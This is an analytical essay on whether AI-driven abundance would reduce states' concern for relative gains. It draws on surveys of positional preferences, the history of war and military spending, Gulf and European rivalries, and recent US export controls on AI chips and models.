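MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who bargain now might get most of what they want just by securing the things they soon have enough of. Once they are very rich, they may care only about goals for which more is always better, and be much harder to satisfy. That favours making deals about the long-run future early. But *How to Make the Future Better* recommends putting off decisions about space because nobody yet knows enough to make them well. Governments could perhaps secure each side a minimum share now and decide the rest later.

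### Threats

The same differences in values that make trade possible also make threats possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would probably rather she had never been there. A state could similarly threaten to persecute people in its territory who share a rival's faith.

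Abundance would make such threats easier to carry out. Suppose B thinks that spending a unit of resources on causing suffering does a hundred times as much harm as spending it well does good. If states used 1% of all resources to carry out threats, B would think the harm outweighed the good done by the other 99%. Even a small risk of this could spoil a future in which both sides were rich and had divided everything fairly.

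One proposed remedy is to have fewer independent powers making threats. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, an online discussion from March 2026, the commenter OscarD suggests that the United States and China build a joint superintelligence designed to pursue the good, partly to avoid wars, threats and wasteful competition in space. The two countries would first have to agree on what the good is. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will converge on an answer, even with superintelligent advice. They are also unsure that all sides would accept a legal system able to prevent threats, or that such a system would last.

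## Surveys and experiments on relative gains

The earlier calculations used illustrative values of k, a state's sensitivity to relative gains. Researchers cannot measure a government's k in a laboratory, but they have asked ordinary people to choose between growing richer and staying ahead.

### Americans and Japan in 1990

In a July 1990 poll by the Wall Street Journal and NBC News, 86% of Americans surveyed preferred slower growth in both the United States and Japan to faster growth that let Japan take the lead, according to Schweller. If they meant it, most Americans would have given up some wealth to keep a military ally from gaining more than they did.

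Schweller paraphrases the question, and its exact wording could matter a good deal. A question about letting Japan lead draws more attention to rank than a pair of growth rates would. Teixeira and Molyneux (1993), in *Economic Nationalism and the Future of American Politics*, reviewed hundreds of poll questions from these years. In one 1989 poll, almost 60% of Americans named Japan as the world's leading economic power, and fewer than 30% named the United States. Many people in the 1990 poll may therefore have thought Japan already led.

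Americans were also afraid of Japan. In 1990 they saw its economic power as a bigger threat to national security than the Soviet Union's military power, and 45% agreed that the Japanese could bring the country "to its knees economically if they wanted to". But when pollsters asked why the trade deficit worried them, the top answer was always the loss of American jobs. Anyone who assumed that Japan's faster growth would eliminate American jobs was rejecting a deal they didn't expect to make them richer. The 86% probably includes some of these people and some who minded second place for its own sake, but we can't tell them apart from the poll results.

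### Two imaginary worlds

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway offered a cleaner choice in 1998. In one world, you earn $50,000 a year and everyone else earns $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and everyone else earns $200,000. They gave their 12-question survey to 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health, and 48% chose the first world, as Harvard Magazine reported. (People sometimes retell this as a majority.)

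This answer implies a minimum value of k. Moving from the first world to the second doubles your income once and doubles everyone else's three times. If you value income by its logarithm, and each doubling of other people's income is as bad for you as losing k doublings of your own, you should prefer the first world when 3k is greater than 1. Under these assumptions, almost half of the respondents had a k above one third.

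Respondents may have had other reasons for choosing the lower income. Someone who thinks $50,000 is plenty gives up little by refusing another $50,000, so even a small k could decide the choice. Solnick and Hemenway told people that prices would be the same in both worlds, but a person who earns twice as much as everyone else can still outbid them for the best house. Respondents might want a high position for what it buys, just as a state might want it for safety.

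In *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005), Alpizar and colleagues estimated that about 45% of the benefit of a higher income comes from the rise in relative income, which corresponds to a k of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale. In the earlier example of a grab for 90% of a thousandfold total, a state with that k should accept up to a 26% risk of failure, compared with 8% for a state indifferent to its rival.

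People also care more about relative position for some goods than for others. *Mea Culpa*, a blog post that collects such findings, quotes the 1998 study as reporting that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. A second survey, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), found that health and safety were among the least positional. That fits Keynes's idea of absolute needs, although a country's safety, unlike most people's, depends partly on how strong its neighbours are.

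Their respondents were also more likely to choose relative position for public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than for private ones. If people feel the same way about what their country has, k could be higher for national wealth than for personal income. But other researchers have found the opposite, with people caring more about relative position for houses and cars than for public goods, so this evidence is weak.

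Alpizar and colleagues found that these categories overlap. Their respondents cared about relative consumption even for vacations and insurance, and about absolute consumption even for cars and housing.

All of these choices were hypothetical. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* disputes the survey evidence and argues that people's actual choices show an interest in real income, not relative income. Migration seems to support this, since millions of people have moved to richer countries where they start near the bottom. But they may still compare themselves with the people they left behind.

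*The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) finds that professional athletes perform worse when they earn less than the average salary and the gap widens. The effect was stronger in high-performing teams, so success did not seem to make players less sensitive to rank. However, managers may pay a player less because they correctly expect him to perform worse, so the salary gap may not be what lowers his performance.

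### When another country gains more

David Rousseau (2002) asked undergraduates at four American universities and, separately, members of the public in Virginia whether they would support a trade agreement that brought small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. He named Russia, China, Japan or Canada at random as the other country. People were more willing to let Russia or Canada gain than China or Japan.

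Russia had thousands of nuclear warheads and Japan was an ally, so fear of attack can't explain this ranking. Japan had the world's second-largest economy and China's was growing fast, which fits Lieshout's suggestion that states worry most about those close behind them. But Yeung and Quek point out in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (2022) that Rousseau varied who gained but never how much, so his results show whose gains people mind, but not how large k is.

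Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro (2001) wrote 12 scenarios that varied how the gains from trade were divided, whether the partner was an ally or an enemy, and whether it was rich or poor. Americans were most in favour of restricting trade when the United States lost ground to a wealthy enemy. Abundance would make every enemy wealthy, so this result counts against the hope that it would make states stop caring about relative position. But respondents may have taken "wealthy" to mean richer than most other countries, in which case abundance for all would leave fewer partners that seemed wealthy.

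The most encouraging result comes from Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017). They told a national sample of Americans that a trade policy would create a set number of jobs at home, and varied whether the other country gained or lost jobs. On average, the effect on the other country made no difference, and people supported the policy as long as it helped American workers. Some respondents did oppose a policy more when the other country gained too. They tended to be Republicans, and either believed that one country gains jobs only when another loses them or scored high on social dominance orientation, a measure of how much someone favours hierarchy between groups.

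Yeung and Quek suspected that two reactions to the other country's job losses had cancelled out, because some people like the United States pulling further ahead and some dislike foreigners suffering. To separate the two, they surveyed 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China. Some read about a plan to remove import limits, which would benefit citizens of both countries. Others read about a plan to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt citizens of the other country. Half of each group also learned that the other country's gains or losses would be larger than America's gains. Everyone rated the plan from 0 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly favour).

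| Plan and partner | Average rating without the extra information | Average rating with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, China | 4.40 | 3.69 | −0.71 |
| Both gain, unnamed country | 4.88 | 4.59 | −0.29 |
| US gains and China loses | 3.39 | 2.82 | −0.57 |
| US gains and unnamed country loses | 3.38 | 2.57 | −0.80 |

People minded when China gained more, and the effect was more than twice as large as for an unnamed country, where it could have been due to chance. But the average rating stayed above the midpoint of 3, so Americans as a group still leaned towards a deal that would enrich China more than themselves, even during a trade war. This result differs greatly from the 86% in 1990.

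The bottom half of the table is harder to reconcile with realism. People liked the second plan less when they learned that China would lose heavily, but they should have liked it more if they simply wanted to be ahead of China. In their written explanations, many said that they did not want to hurt anyone, and the share who gave such reasons rose by 16 percentage points. Worries about Chinese retaliation did not become more common.

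No single value of k fits these respondents. They counted a rival's larger gain as a partial loss of their own, so k was above zero, but they also disliked seeing the rival lose more than they did, as if k were below zero. Abundance would mostly put people in the first situation, because everyone would be gaining. They might even feel little guilt about taking something from a rival who still ended up far richer than before.

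A concern for fairness could also explain the top half of the table. Yeung and Quek cite Brutger and Rathbun, who found that a dislike of unequal outcomes affects Americans' views of trade even when both sides gain. Someone who objects to China's larger gain for this reason should accept an equal division and should also object if the United States gains more. Someone who wants the United States to win would do neither. Yeung and Quek did not test the case where both sides gain and the United States gains more.

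People can also be too hostile to a rival country to care about the terms of a deal. *Trade as a Foreign Policy Issue* reports survey experiments in three countries, where people mostly favoured matching the other country's policy, whether cooperation or protection, especially with allies such as Canada, Germany and Japan. However, a significant share wanted no cooperation with China or Russia whatever those countries did. How strongly people saw the other country as a political adversary was one of the best predictors of their answers.

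Japan appears in that study as a friend. It was also an ally in 1990, when many Americans feared its growth, but its economy later stagnated. Americans produced roughly 50% more per person in 2018 than in 1990, yet their worry had moved to China instead of disappearing. This is weak evidence, since the polls asked different questions, but it suggests that concern about relative gains depends more on the rival's progress than on how well off people are.

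### Whether concern for position fades with income

Solnick and Hemenway (2005) found no significant effect of income on how often survey respondents chose relative position, which is some evidence against the idea that people care less about rank as they grow richer. But their respondents all lived in a rich country, and no such survey has covered a society where the typical person is a thousand times richer than the average American today.

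In rich Western countries, people tend to be less satisfied when the people they compare themselves with earn more. In developing and former communist countries, the evidence is mixed, and some people seem happier when others prosper. In a fast-changing economy, people may take a neighbour's success as a sign that they will soon prosper too. If so, early gains from AI in one country might encourage other countries for a while, but they would become resentful if their own gains did not follow.

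The best-known evidence on this question comes from the debate over the Easterlin paradox. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noted that richer people in a country report being happier than poorer people, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen after the Second World War, even though incomes had. He argued that people judge their income against what others have, so nobody feels better off when everyone's income rises together.

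In the same formula, doubling your income adds one unit of happiness if others' incomes stay the same, but 1 − k units if everyone's income doubles. Easterlin's finding that general growth adds no happiness would make k equal to 1, the purely positional case.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged him in 2008 with data from many more countries. People in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and each doubling of income went with about the same rise in satisfaction within countries as between them. They found no level beyond which higher income was no longer associated with greater satisfaction. They also argued that changes in the survey questions had hidden a real improvement in Japan, a famous case of growth without rising happiness. The United States remained an exception. If growth over time helps as much as these comparisons suggest, k is close to zero.

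Easterlin and his co-authors replied that critics had confused short-run movements with long-run trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers in booms, so it moves with income over a few years. They found that over ten years or more, happiness does not rise faster in countries whose economies grow faster. In 2020 Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor defended that conclusion again with longer data series. The dispute continues, partly because few countries have the decades of surveys with the same questions needed to measure a long-run trend.

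Neither side's evidence gives a direct estimate of k for states. Easterlin's evidence may exaggerate k, because people may get used to being rich, which would keep happiness flat even if they never compared themselves with others. Comparisons between countries may understate k. Danes may be happier than Kenyans because they have more or because they know they rank higher in the world, and a survey taken in one year can't separate these explanations. If rank is part of the reason, raising every country's income a thousandfold would increase happiness less than Stevenson and Wolfers's figures imply.

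Most of this debate also concerns comparisons with neighbours and colleagues, and how much people care about those may not predict how much they care about their country's relative position. An American who resents a richer colleague, for example, may not care whether China's output exceeds America's.

### From respondents to governments

Governments do not always follow their citizens' preferences. Voters in 1990 may have wanted to hold Japan back, and according to Teixeira and Molyneux, all five Democratic candidates in the 1992 presidential race took up at least some of these themes. Teixeira and Molyneux also reported growing opposition to the North American Free Trade Agreement, but Congress still approved it in 1993 with President Clinton's support.

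A government can also care more about rank than its voters do. In *The America First Conception of National Interest*, Maeda names the pursuit of relative gains as one of three features of the Trump administration's foreign policy. Another is a shorter time horizon, which matters because Drexler's case for restraint depends on governments weighing the whole expansion at once. Americans in Yeung and Quek's survey leaned on average towards letting China gain more, but the survey sampled the public, not the officials who negotiate with Beijing.

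Historians of trade policy also have trouble identifying motives. *Trading with the Enemy* argues that earlier studies exaggerated how much states cared about relative gains because they failed to separate policies aimed at security from those aimed at prosperity. It examines Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and America's trade with Japan before the Second, and concludes that relative gains are not very important when there are several great powers. Both pairs of countries later fought each other, so low concern for relative gains in trade does little to protect against war.

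The surveys also didn't test gains anywhere near as large as those abundance would bring. Solnick and Hemenway offered people twice the income, and Yeung and Quek gave no figures for the gains. Nobody knows whether someone who gives up a doubling of income to stay ahead of others would also give up a thousandfold increase.

### An experiment with a growing total

Researchers could easily ask respondents to choose between two futures for their country. In the first, it produces twice as much as its rival. In the second, it produces more than in the first, but only half as much as its rival. Solnick and Hemenway used the same proportions for incomes, and researchers could repeat the question with larger and larger gains in the country's output.

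| Own output in the richer future, compared with the poorer one | Own gain, in doublings | Rival's gain, in doublings | k above which the poorer future is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 10 times | 3.3 | 5.3 | 0.62 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 8.6 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 12.0 | 0.83 |

The rival always gains two more doublings, but this difference matters less as the overall gain grows. Someone with a k of 0.45 should choose the poorer future when the richer one offers twice the output, but the richer one when it offers ten times the output. The multiple at which people switch therefore gives an estimate of their k. If many still preferred the poorer future when the richer one offered a thousand times the output, either their k would be very high or so much extra wealth would be worth little to them.

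To tell which, the researchers could add a gamble that involves no rival. Respondents would choose between a certain doubling of their country's output and an even chance of quadrupling it or leaving it unchanged. Anyone who values output by its logarithm should be indifferent, and anyone for whom the value of extra output diminishes faster than that should take the certain doubling.

Half of the respondents could also read a guarantee that neither country could attack or coerce the other, which would show how much of any refusal came from fear. Additional groups could read versions that name China as the rival or leave the rival unnamed.

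A survey that tested four sizes of gain and two kinds of rival, each with and without the guarantee, would have 16 groups. Yeung and Quek had about 217 people in each of their eight groups, so 16 groups of that size would need roughly 3,500 people.

None of the studies above did this. Alpizar and colleagues came closest, with an estimate much like k, but for people's own incomes. The most useful respondents would be officials and officers, and Renshon has shown that some political and military leaders will take part in experiments. A laboratory experiment with real money would better test whether people's stated choices are sincere, but it would be expensive. If the poorer outcome paid a participant $1, the thousandfold outcome would have to pay the participant $1,000 and the rival $2,000.

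## How states have behaved as they grew rich

No government has yet seen its country's output rise a thousandfold, but many countries are ten or more times richer per person than they were two centuries ago. If plenty makes states care less about relative position, there should be some sign of it in what these states have fought over, how heavily they have armed, and how they have treated rivals that were also growing richer.

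### World income and great-power war since 1820

Income per head worldwide rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to almost fourteen times its 1820 level, according to estimates in the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). The world's population grew more than sevenfold over the same period, so total output rose roughly a hundredfold. By size alone, that increase would count as abundance, though it has plainly not met every material need.

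Growth was also slow. Income per head rose by about 1.3% a year, or 14% in a typical decade, so governments had generations to get used to each other's new strength. They would not have that time if growth were tenfold in ten years.

War has not declined steadily over these two centuries. Europe's great powers did not fight each other between 1815 and 1854, or between 1871 and 1914, but then fought two world wars in 31 years. No large direct war between great powers has occurred since American and Chinese troops fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Levy (2014), in *War in the Modern Great Power System*, finds that over five centuries such wars became rarer but more serious in every respect except how long they lasted. His series begins in the late fifteenth century, long before modern growth, so growth can't be the whole reason they became rarer, though it does help explain why they became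 so destructive.

The First World War is the hardest case for the view that wealth brings peace. The countries that went to war in 1914 included the richest in Europe, where incomes had more than doubled since 1820, and Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners. In 1910 the British writer Norman Angell had argued that war was no longer profitable, because a modern country's wealth depends on credit, which conquest would destroy. He claimed only that war would be futile, though people sometimes mock him for predicting that it was impossible. The victors' debts after 1918 suggest that he was right about the profits, but governments had fought for other reasons. One was the German fear of a stronger Russia, so a neighbour's growth added to the danger of war.

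*The Invisible Hand of Peace* defends a version of the economic argument that is consistent with the outbreak of the First World War. It attributes two centuries of peace between some states to private property and competitive markets, not to income, and applies this theory to both the war and the friendship between Britain and the United States. If that is right, peace depends on who owns the wealth and how freely it moves. AI could make everyone richer while concentrating ownership in a few companies or in governments, in which case the theory would give little reason to expect peace.

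The peace since 1953 fits better with the hope that abundance would make states stop caring about relative position, but it has too many possible causes to show that wealth produced it. An article in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune lists nuclear weapons and American dominance, which may be temporary, among the rival explanations for the decline of war. Democracy and permanent alliances also spread during the decades when the world economy was growing fastest. We can't separate the effect of wealth from these other causes, because there was no Cold War between poor superpowers, or between rich ones without nuclear weapons, to use as a comparison.

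### Richer countries have not started fewer disputes

Great-power wars are so rare that a few decisions can change the whole pattern. *The Frequency of Wars* (Harrison and Wolf, 2011) uses a much larger set of events, counting the pairs of countries in a military dispute with each other in each year from 1870 to 2001, including disputes in which one side only displayed its forces.

The number of pairs of states in a dispute rose by about 2% a year, or roughly thirteenfold overall. Most of this increase reflects the break-up of empires. There were fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century, so the number of possible pairs rose from around a thousand to over 17,000. The chance that a given pair was in a dispute varied widely, showed no lasting trend, and was lower in 2001 than in the 1870s.

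To see which countries start disputes, Harrison and Wolf also rank all countries each year by size of economy and by income per head. Half of the countries that started a dispute had a larger economy than 74% of all countries at the time, so big economies start more than their share. Income per head made almost no difference. A quarter of the countries that started disputes were richer per person than 76% of all countries, almost exactly what chance would produce.

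This counts against the idea that a comfortable population makes a state less quarrelsome. But a ranking can only compare rich countries with poor ones in the same year. It can't show how countries would behave if they all became a thousand times richer, and a state whose rank stayed the same may have changed its conduct as the whole world grew richer.

Harrison and Wolf suspect that growth in trade and democracy had offsetting effects. It may have made people less willing to fight, but it also helped governments to tax, borrow and buy weapons. Trade and disputes rose together between 1870 and 1913. Abundance would increase the capacity to fight far more than industrialisation did, so it would have to make people much less willing to fight to offset that increase.

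### What rich states fight over

Counts of disputes also hide changes in what states fight over. The political scientist Erik Gartzke made the best-known argument about this in "The Capitalist Peace" (2007). He expected development to reduce fights over land and resources, for much the same reasons as Rosecrance, but not to end fights over policy, such as who governs a third country or whose rules apply there. Rich states may care about such issues as much as poor ones do, and can better afford to act on them.

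Gartzke tested this with a statistical model of how the chance of a military dispute between two states in a given year, from 1950 to 1992, varied with their income per head, the openness of their financial markets, the similarity of their foreign policy interests, and democracy. Higher income per head was associated with fewer disputes between neighbours, who are the most likely to fight over land, but with more disputes between distant states. Open financial markets and similar interests were also associated with peace, and once he had accounted for them, democracy no longer seemed to matter.

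That last result is the most contested. Allan Dafoe reanalysed the data in 2011 and found that democracy still went with peace. The finding about neighbours is less controversial, but peace also makes countries rich, because firms build factories where they don't expect an invasion. So the peace may come first, as Keynes assumed.

Gartzke's two findings about development are consistent if wealth makes nearby land less worth taking and distant places easier to reach. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013), which covers military disputes between 1870 and 2000, provides evidence for the second effect. It finds that states projected power more often and farther from home when they had more wealth or when doing so became cheaper. Abundance would make states wealthier and power projection cheaper. A state with nearly free fuel and robot-built ships could keep forces in places where it has never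 had any.

Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, argue that the source of a state's wealth matters as well as the amount. A state that lives on land rents, meaning income from farmland, oil or minerals, has reason to seize more land. A state that lives by making and selling things wants access to distant markets instead. They therefore predict that states that depend less on territory will fight over it less and invest more in forces that can operate far away, and they test both predictions.

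Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 illustrates the first motive. Kuwait's wealth came from oil, which an invader could pump with hired labour, so there was a reason to invade it that doesn't apply to a rich country like Switzerland. Iraq, which also depended on oil and owed large debts, seized the whole country.

On this theory, a lot depends on the kind of wealth AI creates. If it came mainly from ideas and software, states might care less about land, as the record of industrial countries suggests. If it came from mines, power plants and data centres that run without a workforce, it would be more like Kuwait's oil. Even wealth from ideas and software would not make a state indifferent to its relative position. The United States rarely fights its neighbours for land, but it keeps eleven large aircraft carriers, partly to secure access to places it does not want to own.

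Past patterns may also be a poor guide to a technology that changes the sources of national power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that industrialisation made access to certain resources, and the factories to use them, newly central to national strength. It expects AI to change both how states create power and why they use it against each other. A government that learned from the twentieth century that territory was no longer valuable to gain could find that some of it, such as sites with cheap energy or rare minerals, has become valuable again.

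### Whether people in rich countries will fight

Governments need people to fight their wars, and richer people may be less willing to do so. *Declining willingness to fight for one's country* (Inglehart, Puranen and Welzel, 2015) analysed three decades of opinion surveys from countries that hold 90% of the world's population. The surveys asked people whether they would be willing to fight for their country in a war. Between the early 1980s and the late 2000s, willingness fell in most of the countries that were tracked for at least ten years.

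Inglehart and colleagues attribute this to rising security and opportunity. People who expect to live long and can choose how to live become more tolerant and have more to lose by dying young. This is the most direct evidence that prosperity can change what people want, rather than which actions serve their government's interests.

Later rounds of the same surveys, which run to 2022, still show lower willingness than before in most countries. But willingness has risen in about a quarter of the countries with at least ten years of data, compared with about 15% in the earlier analysis. In Germany, it fell from between 45% and 50% in the 1980s and 1990s to 34% in 2006, then recovered to just over 50% by 2018. In Slovenia, it fell from 95% in 1992 to 63% in 2011, then rose to 80% in 2017. Both countries were richer at the end of these recoveries than at the low point.

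Fear seems to account for part of the reversal. People are more willing to fight if there have been more wars within 500 kilometres of their country in the past ten years. With other factors held at their averages, willingness differs by up to eight percentage points between the least and the most exposed countries. People are less willing when an ally has promised to defend them. People in richer countries still tend to be less willing to fight, but within countries, richer people are, if anything, more willing than poorer people. So getting rich may not by itself make a person reluctant to fight, and some of the apparent effect of prosperity may have come from living somewhere safe.

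People can also be unwilling to join the army and still want their country to stay ahead of China. Rich states have already adapted to this reluctance to fight by replacing conscripts with volunteers and expensive equipment. Autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers further, and if a state needed hardly any, its government could ignore the growing reluctance that Inglehart and colleagues describe, however deep it went.

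### Military spending as a share and as a sum

Military budgets are the most recent test, but the answer depends on the measure. The table uses figures from SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The changes are adjusted for inflation, and the figures for China, Russia and Saudi Arabia are estimates.

| | Spending in 2025, $ billion | Change since 2016 | Share of output in 2016 | Share of output in 2025 |
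|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2,887 | +41% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| United States | 954 | +11% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| China | 336 | +62% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Russia | 190 | +96% | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Germany | 114 | +118% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| India | 92 | +39% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Saudi Arabia | 83 | +12% | 9.2% | 6.5% |

The share of output spent on the military shows how much people give up for their armed forces, and it gives some support to the hope that abundance would make states stop caring about relative position. The United States, India and Saudi Arabia all spent a smaller share in 2025 than in 2016. The American share fell from about 9% in the late 1960s to 3.1% in 2025, while income per person more than doubled. A country that cared only about military power would not have let this share fall as it grew richer.

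Absolute military spending supports the realists. All three of those countries spent more in 2025 than in 2016, and the United States spent more in real terms than it did at the height of the Vietnam War. A rival has to worry about the missiles a state can buy, even if they take up a smaller share of a larger economy.

China spent a modest 1.7% of its output on the military in both 2016 and 2025, but the amount rose by 62% because its economy had grown. The United States spent about four times as much as China in 2016 and 2.8 times as much in 2025. China narrowed the gap without spending a larger share of its output, so an American planner who looked only at that share would have missed the change.

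The great powers of the late nineteenth century typically spent a few percent of their output on arms, and most large states still do. This roughly matches the arms contest described earlier, in which states that value wealth by its logarithm spend a steady share of output on arms. There is no sign so far of the much darker case, in which people run out of other things to want and arms take up most of the economy. But fourteenfold growth in income per head may be too little to reveal it, since even Americans have not run out of things to want.

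Economic growth explains only part of the recent rise in military spending. Judging by SIPRI's figures, world output grew by about a quarter between 2016 and 2025, so military spending would have risen by about as much if its share of output had stayed constant. The rest of the rise came from governments, many of them in rich countries, that chose to spend a larger share of national income on arms. Japan spends 1.4% of its output on the military, its highest share since 1958, and SIPRI attributes the build-up to worries about China and North Korea. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim for 5% of output by 2035, including at least 3.5% for core military spending. These societies are among the most comfortable in history, and a threat was enough to make them reverse decades of decline in the share of output they spend on the military.

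### The Gulf monarchies and western Europe

Wealth alone has not ended rivalry among the monarchies of the Persian Gulf. Qatar is one of the richest countries in the world per person, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are also rich. In June 2017 those two, along with Bahrain and Egypt, cut ties with Qatar, closed its only land border, and barred its ships and planes.

The states blockading Qatar gave it a list of 13 demands. These included closing the television network Al Jazeera, scaling down relations with Iran, shutting a Turkish military base, and ending its alleged support for the Muslim Brotherhood and other groups that its neighbours considered a threat to their rule. The demands concerned whether a small, very rich state could run its own foreign policy and give airtime to its neighbours' critics, and had little to do with scarce resources. This makes the blockade a good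 example of Gartzke's conflict over policy.

The region's older disputes give his other finding some support. Qatar and Bahrain nearly fought over a reef in 1986, and both claimed the Hawar Islands. The case went to the International Court of Justice, which divided the disputed places between them in 2001, and both accepted the judgment. Bahrain joined a blockade of Qatar in 2017, but over a different issue.

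Qatar's wealth helped it refuse the demands. Moody's, the credit rating agency, estimated that Qatar used $38.5 billion to support its economy in the first two months. Qatar flew in dairy cows to replace Saudi milk, opened new shipping routes, and bought warplanes, bringing its orders to 96 modern fighters for an air force that had a dozen ageing ones. The blockade ended in January 2021 without Qatar meeting the main demands. Wealth made Qatar harder to coerce, which fits Jervis's argument about resilient states. It also let both sides keep up the quarrel for three and a half years with little loss of comfort for their citizens.

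Qatar's neighbours blockaded it but did not go to war. The ruler of Kuwait suggested in September 2017 that mediation had prevented a war. The American base in Qatar, the largest in the region, or the troops Turkey sent could also explain the neighbours' restraint.

Western Europe is the strongest counterexample, because states there have come close to no longer minding a neighbour's relative gains. France and Germany fought in 1870, 1914 and 1939, but a fourth war is now almost unthinkable. Germany spent slightly less on its forces than France did in 2016 and about two thirds more in 2025, and France has not armed itself in response. Poland has more reason than most to fear a strong Germany, but its foreign minister said in 2011 that he feared German power less than German inactivity.

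The timing makes it hard to credit wealth for Western Europe's postwar settlement. France, West Germany and four other countries agreed in 1951 to put their coal and steel industries, the basis of any war effort, under a joint authority. Historical estimates suggest that the average German was only slightly richer in 1950 than in 1913. West Germany's leaders therefore gave up sole control of these industries when Germans were about as rich as they had been on the eve of the First World War. The great rise in European living standards came afterwards, and may have helped the settlement last.

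Other differences between the two regions could explain more.

| | Gulf monarchies | Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of income | Oil and gas | Manufacturing and services |
| Government | Hereditary rulers | Elected |
| Trade with neighbours | Small part of the total | Large part of the total |
| Joint institutions | A council that can't bind its members | A union with binding laws and a court |
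| Outside protector | United States | United States |
| Shared enemy | Iran, which some members fear much more than others | The Soviet Union, and now Russia |

The table shows American protection both where rivalry ended and where it continued, so protection can't be enough to end rivalry, though it may be enough to prevent war between the countries it covers. Greece and Turkey have both belonged to NATO since 1952, and each still plans for a fight with the other. Binding institutions, elected governments and a common enemy are more plausible explanations for the end of rivalry. But Western Europe acquired all three at about the same time, soon after the Allies had defeated and occupied Germany, and two regions are too few to tell which mattered most.

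Even in Europe, concern for rank has not disappeared. When the European Union redistributed votes among its members in 2000, France demanded and won as many as Germany, which had over 20 million more people. But this contest took place inside an institution that made it harmless. Europe may have changed less because states wanted different things than because they became less able to harm each other.

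The comparison between the Gulf states and Europe gives little reason to expect that wealth from AI would make states stop caring about relative position. Oil wealth reaches a Gulf government without passing through a large taxpaying workforce, and wealth from automated industry could do the same. If AI made every country rich the way oil made Qatar rich, the Gulf would be the closer precedent, and the wealth would not by itself produce institutions like Europe's.

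### Governments as AI wealth comes into view

Since 2025, governments have had to decide how to treat AI, which might enrich everyone. Their decisions are better evidence about the next decade than about life after abundance. Few governments seem to expect the economy to grow a thousandfold, and all are still in the transition, when even Hassabis thinks it matters who is ahead.

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the limits to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy the earlier rules, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. A government that cared only about absolute gains would not have given up those sales unless it saw a military danger. But the administration did not care only about staying ahead, since in August it let the sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and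 in December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. China discouraged its companies from buying the H20, accepting less computing power now to depend less on a rival.

American limits have since reached AI models, and they affect allies too. Anton Leicht describes them in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. In April 2026, Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected organisations, which included no firm or government outside the United States. When Anthropic planned to widen access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. Later, in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the administration used export controls that in effect cut off access worldwide to another leading model, Claude Fable 5.

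Concern for relative position can lead a government to export technology as well as withhold it. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, the administration also blocked exports of Mythos for a time, then relented because it feared losing its narrow lead to China. Blocking exports of an American model leaves the foreign market to a Chinese one. The same article argues that the two powers' near-equality in AI is good news, because the superpowers agreed to nuclear controls only after the Soviet Union reached parity. Forethought's bargaining model gives this some support, but Wohlforth's argument about rank suggests the opposite.

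Countries that depend on American models face an especially clear choice between absolute and relative gains. Leicht expects those without frontier AI of their own to keep growing towards "abundance, leisure, and health" while the leaders grow much faster. They would do well by today's standards, but he thinks they should still be alarmed, because they would have little to offer the leaders in trade and little means of resisting them. He urges them to accept a relative loss for the sake of absolute gain by adopting the best foreign systems and bargaining for a stake in them. So even his case for putting absolute gain first rests partly on a fear of ending up powerless.

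Many governments are trying to avoid dependence on foreign AI. Leicht reports that government purchasing rules in much of Europe and East Asia already favour domestic models, and that EU officials have repeatedly suggested wider "buy domestic" rules for technology. He expects such rules to leave European firms with worse tools and higher costs.

Europe's motive may be security rather than prestige. After Washington cut off access to Fable 5, any European government could see that an American decision might shut down systems its economy relied on. Wanting protection from that resembles Qatar's reasons for buying aircraft more than Brazil's for buying battleships.
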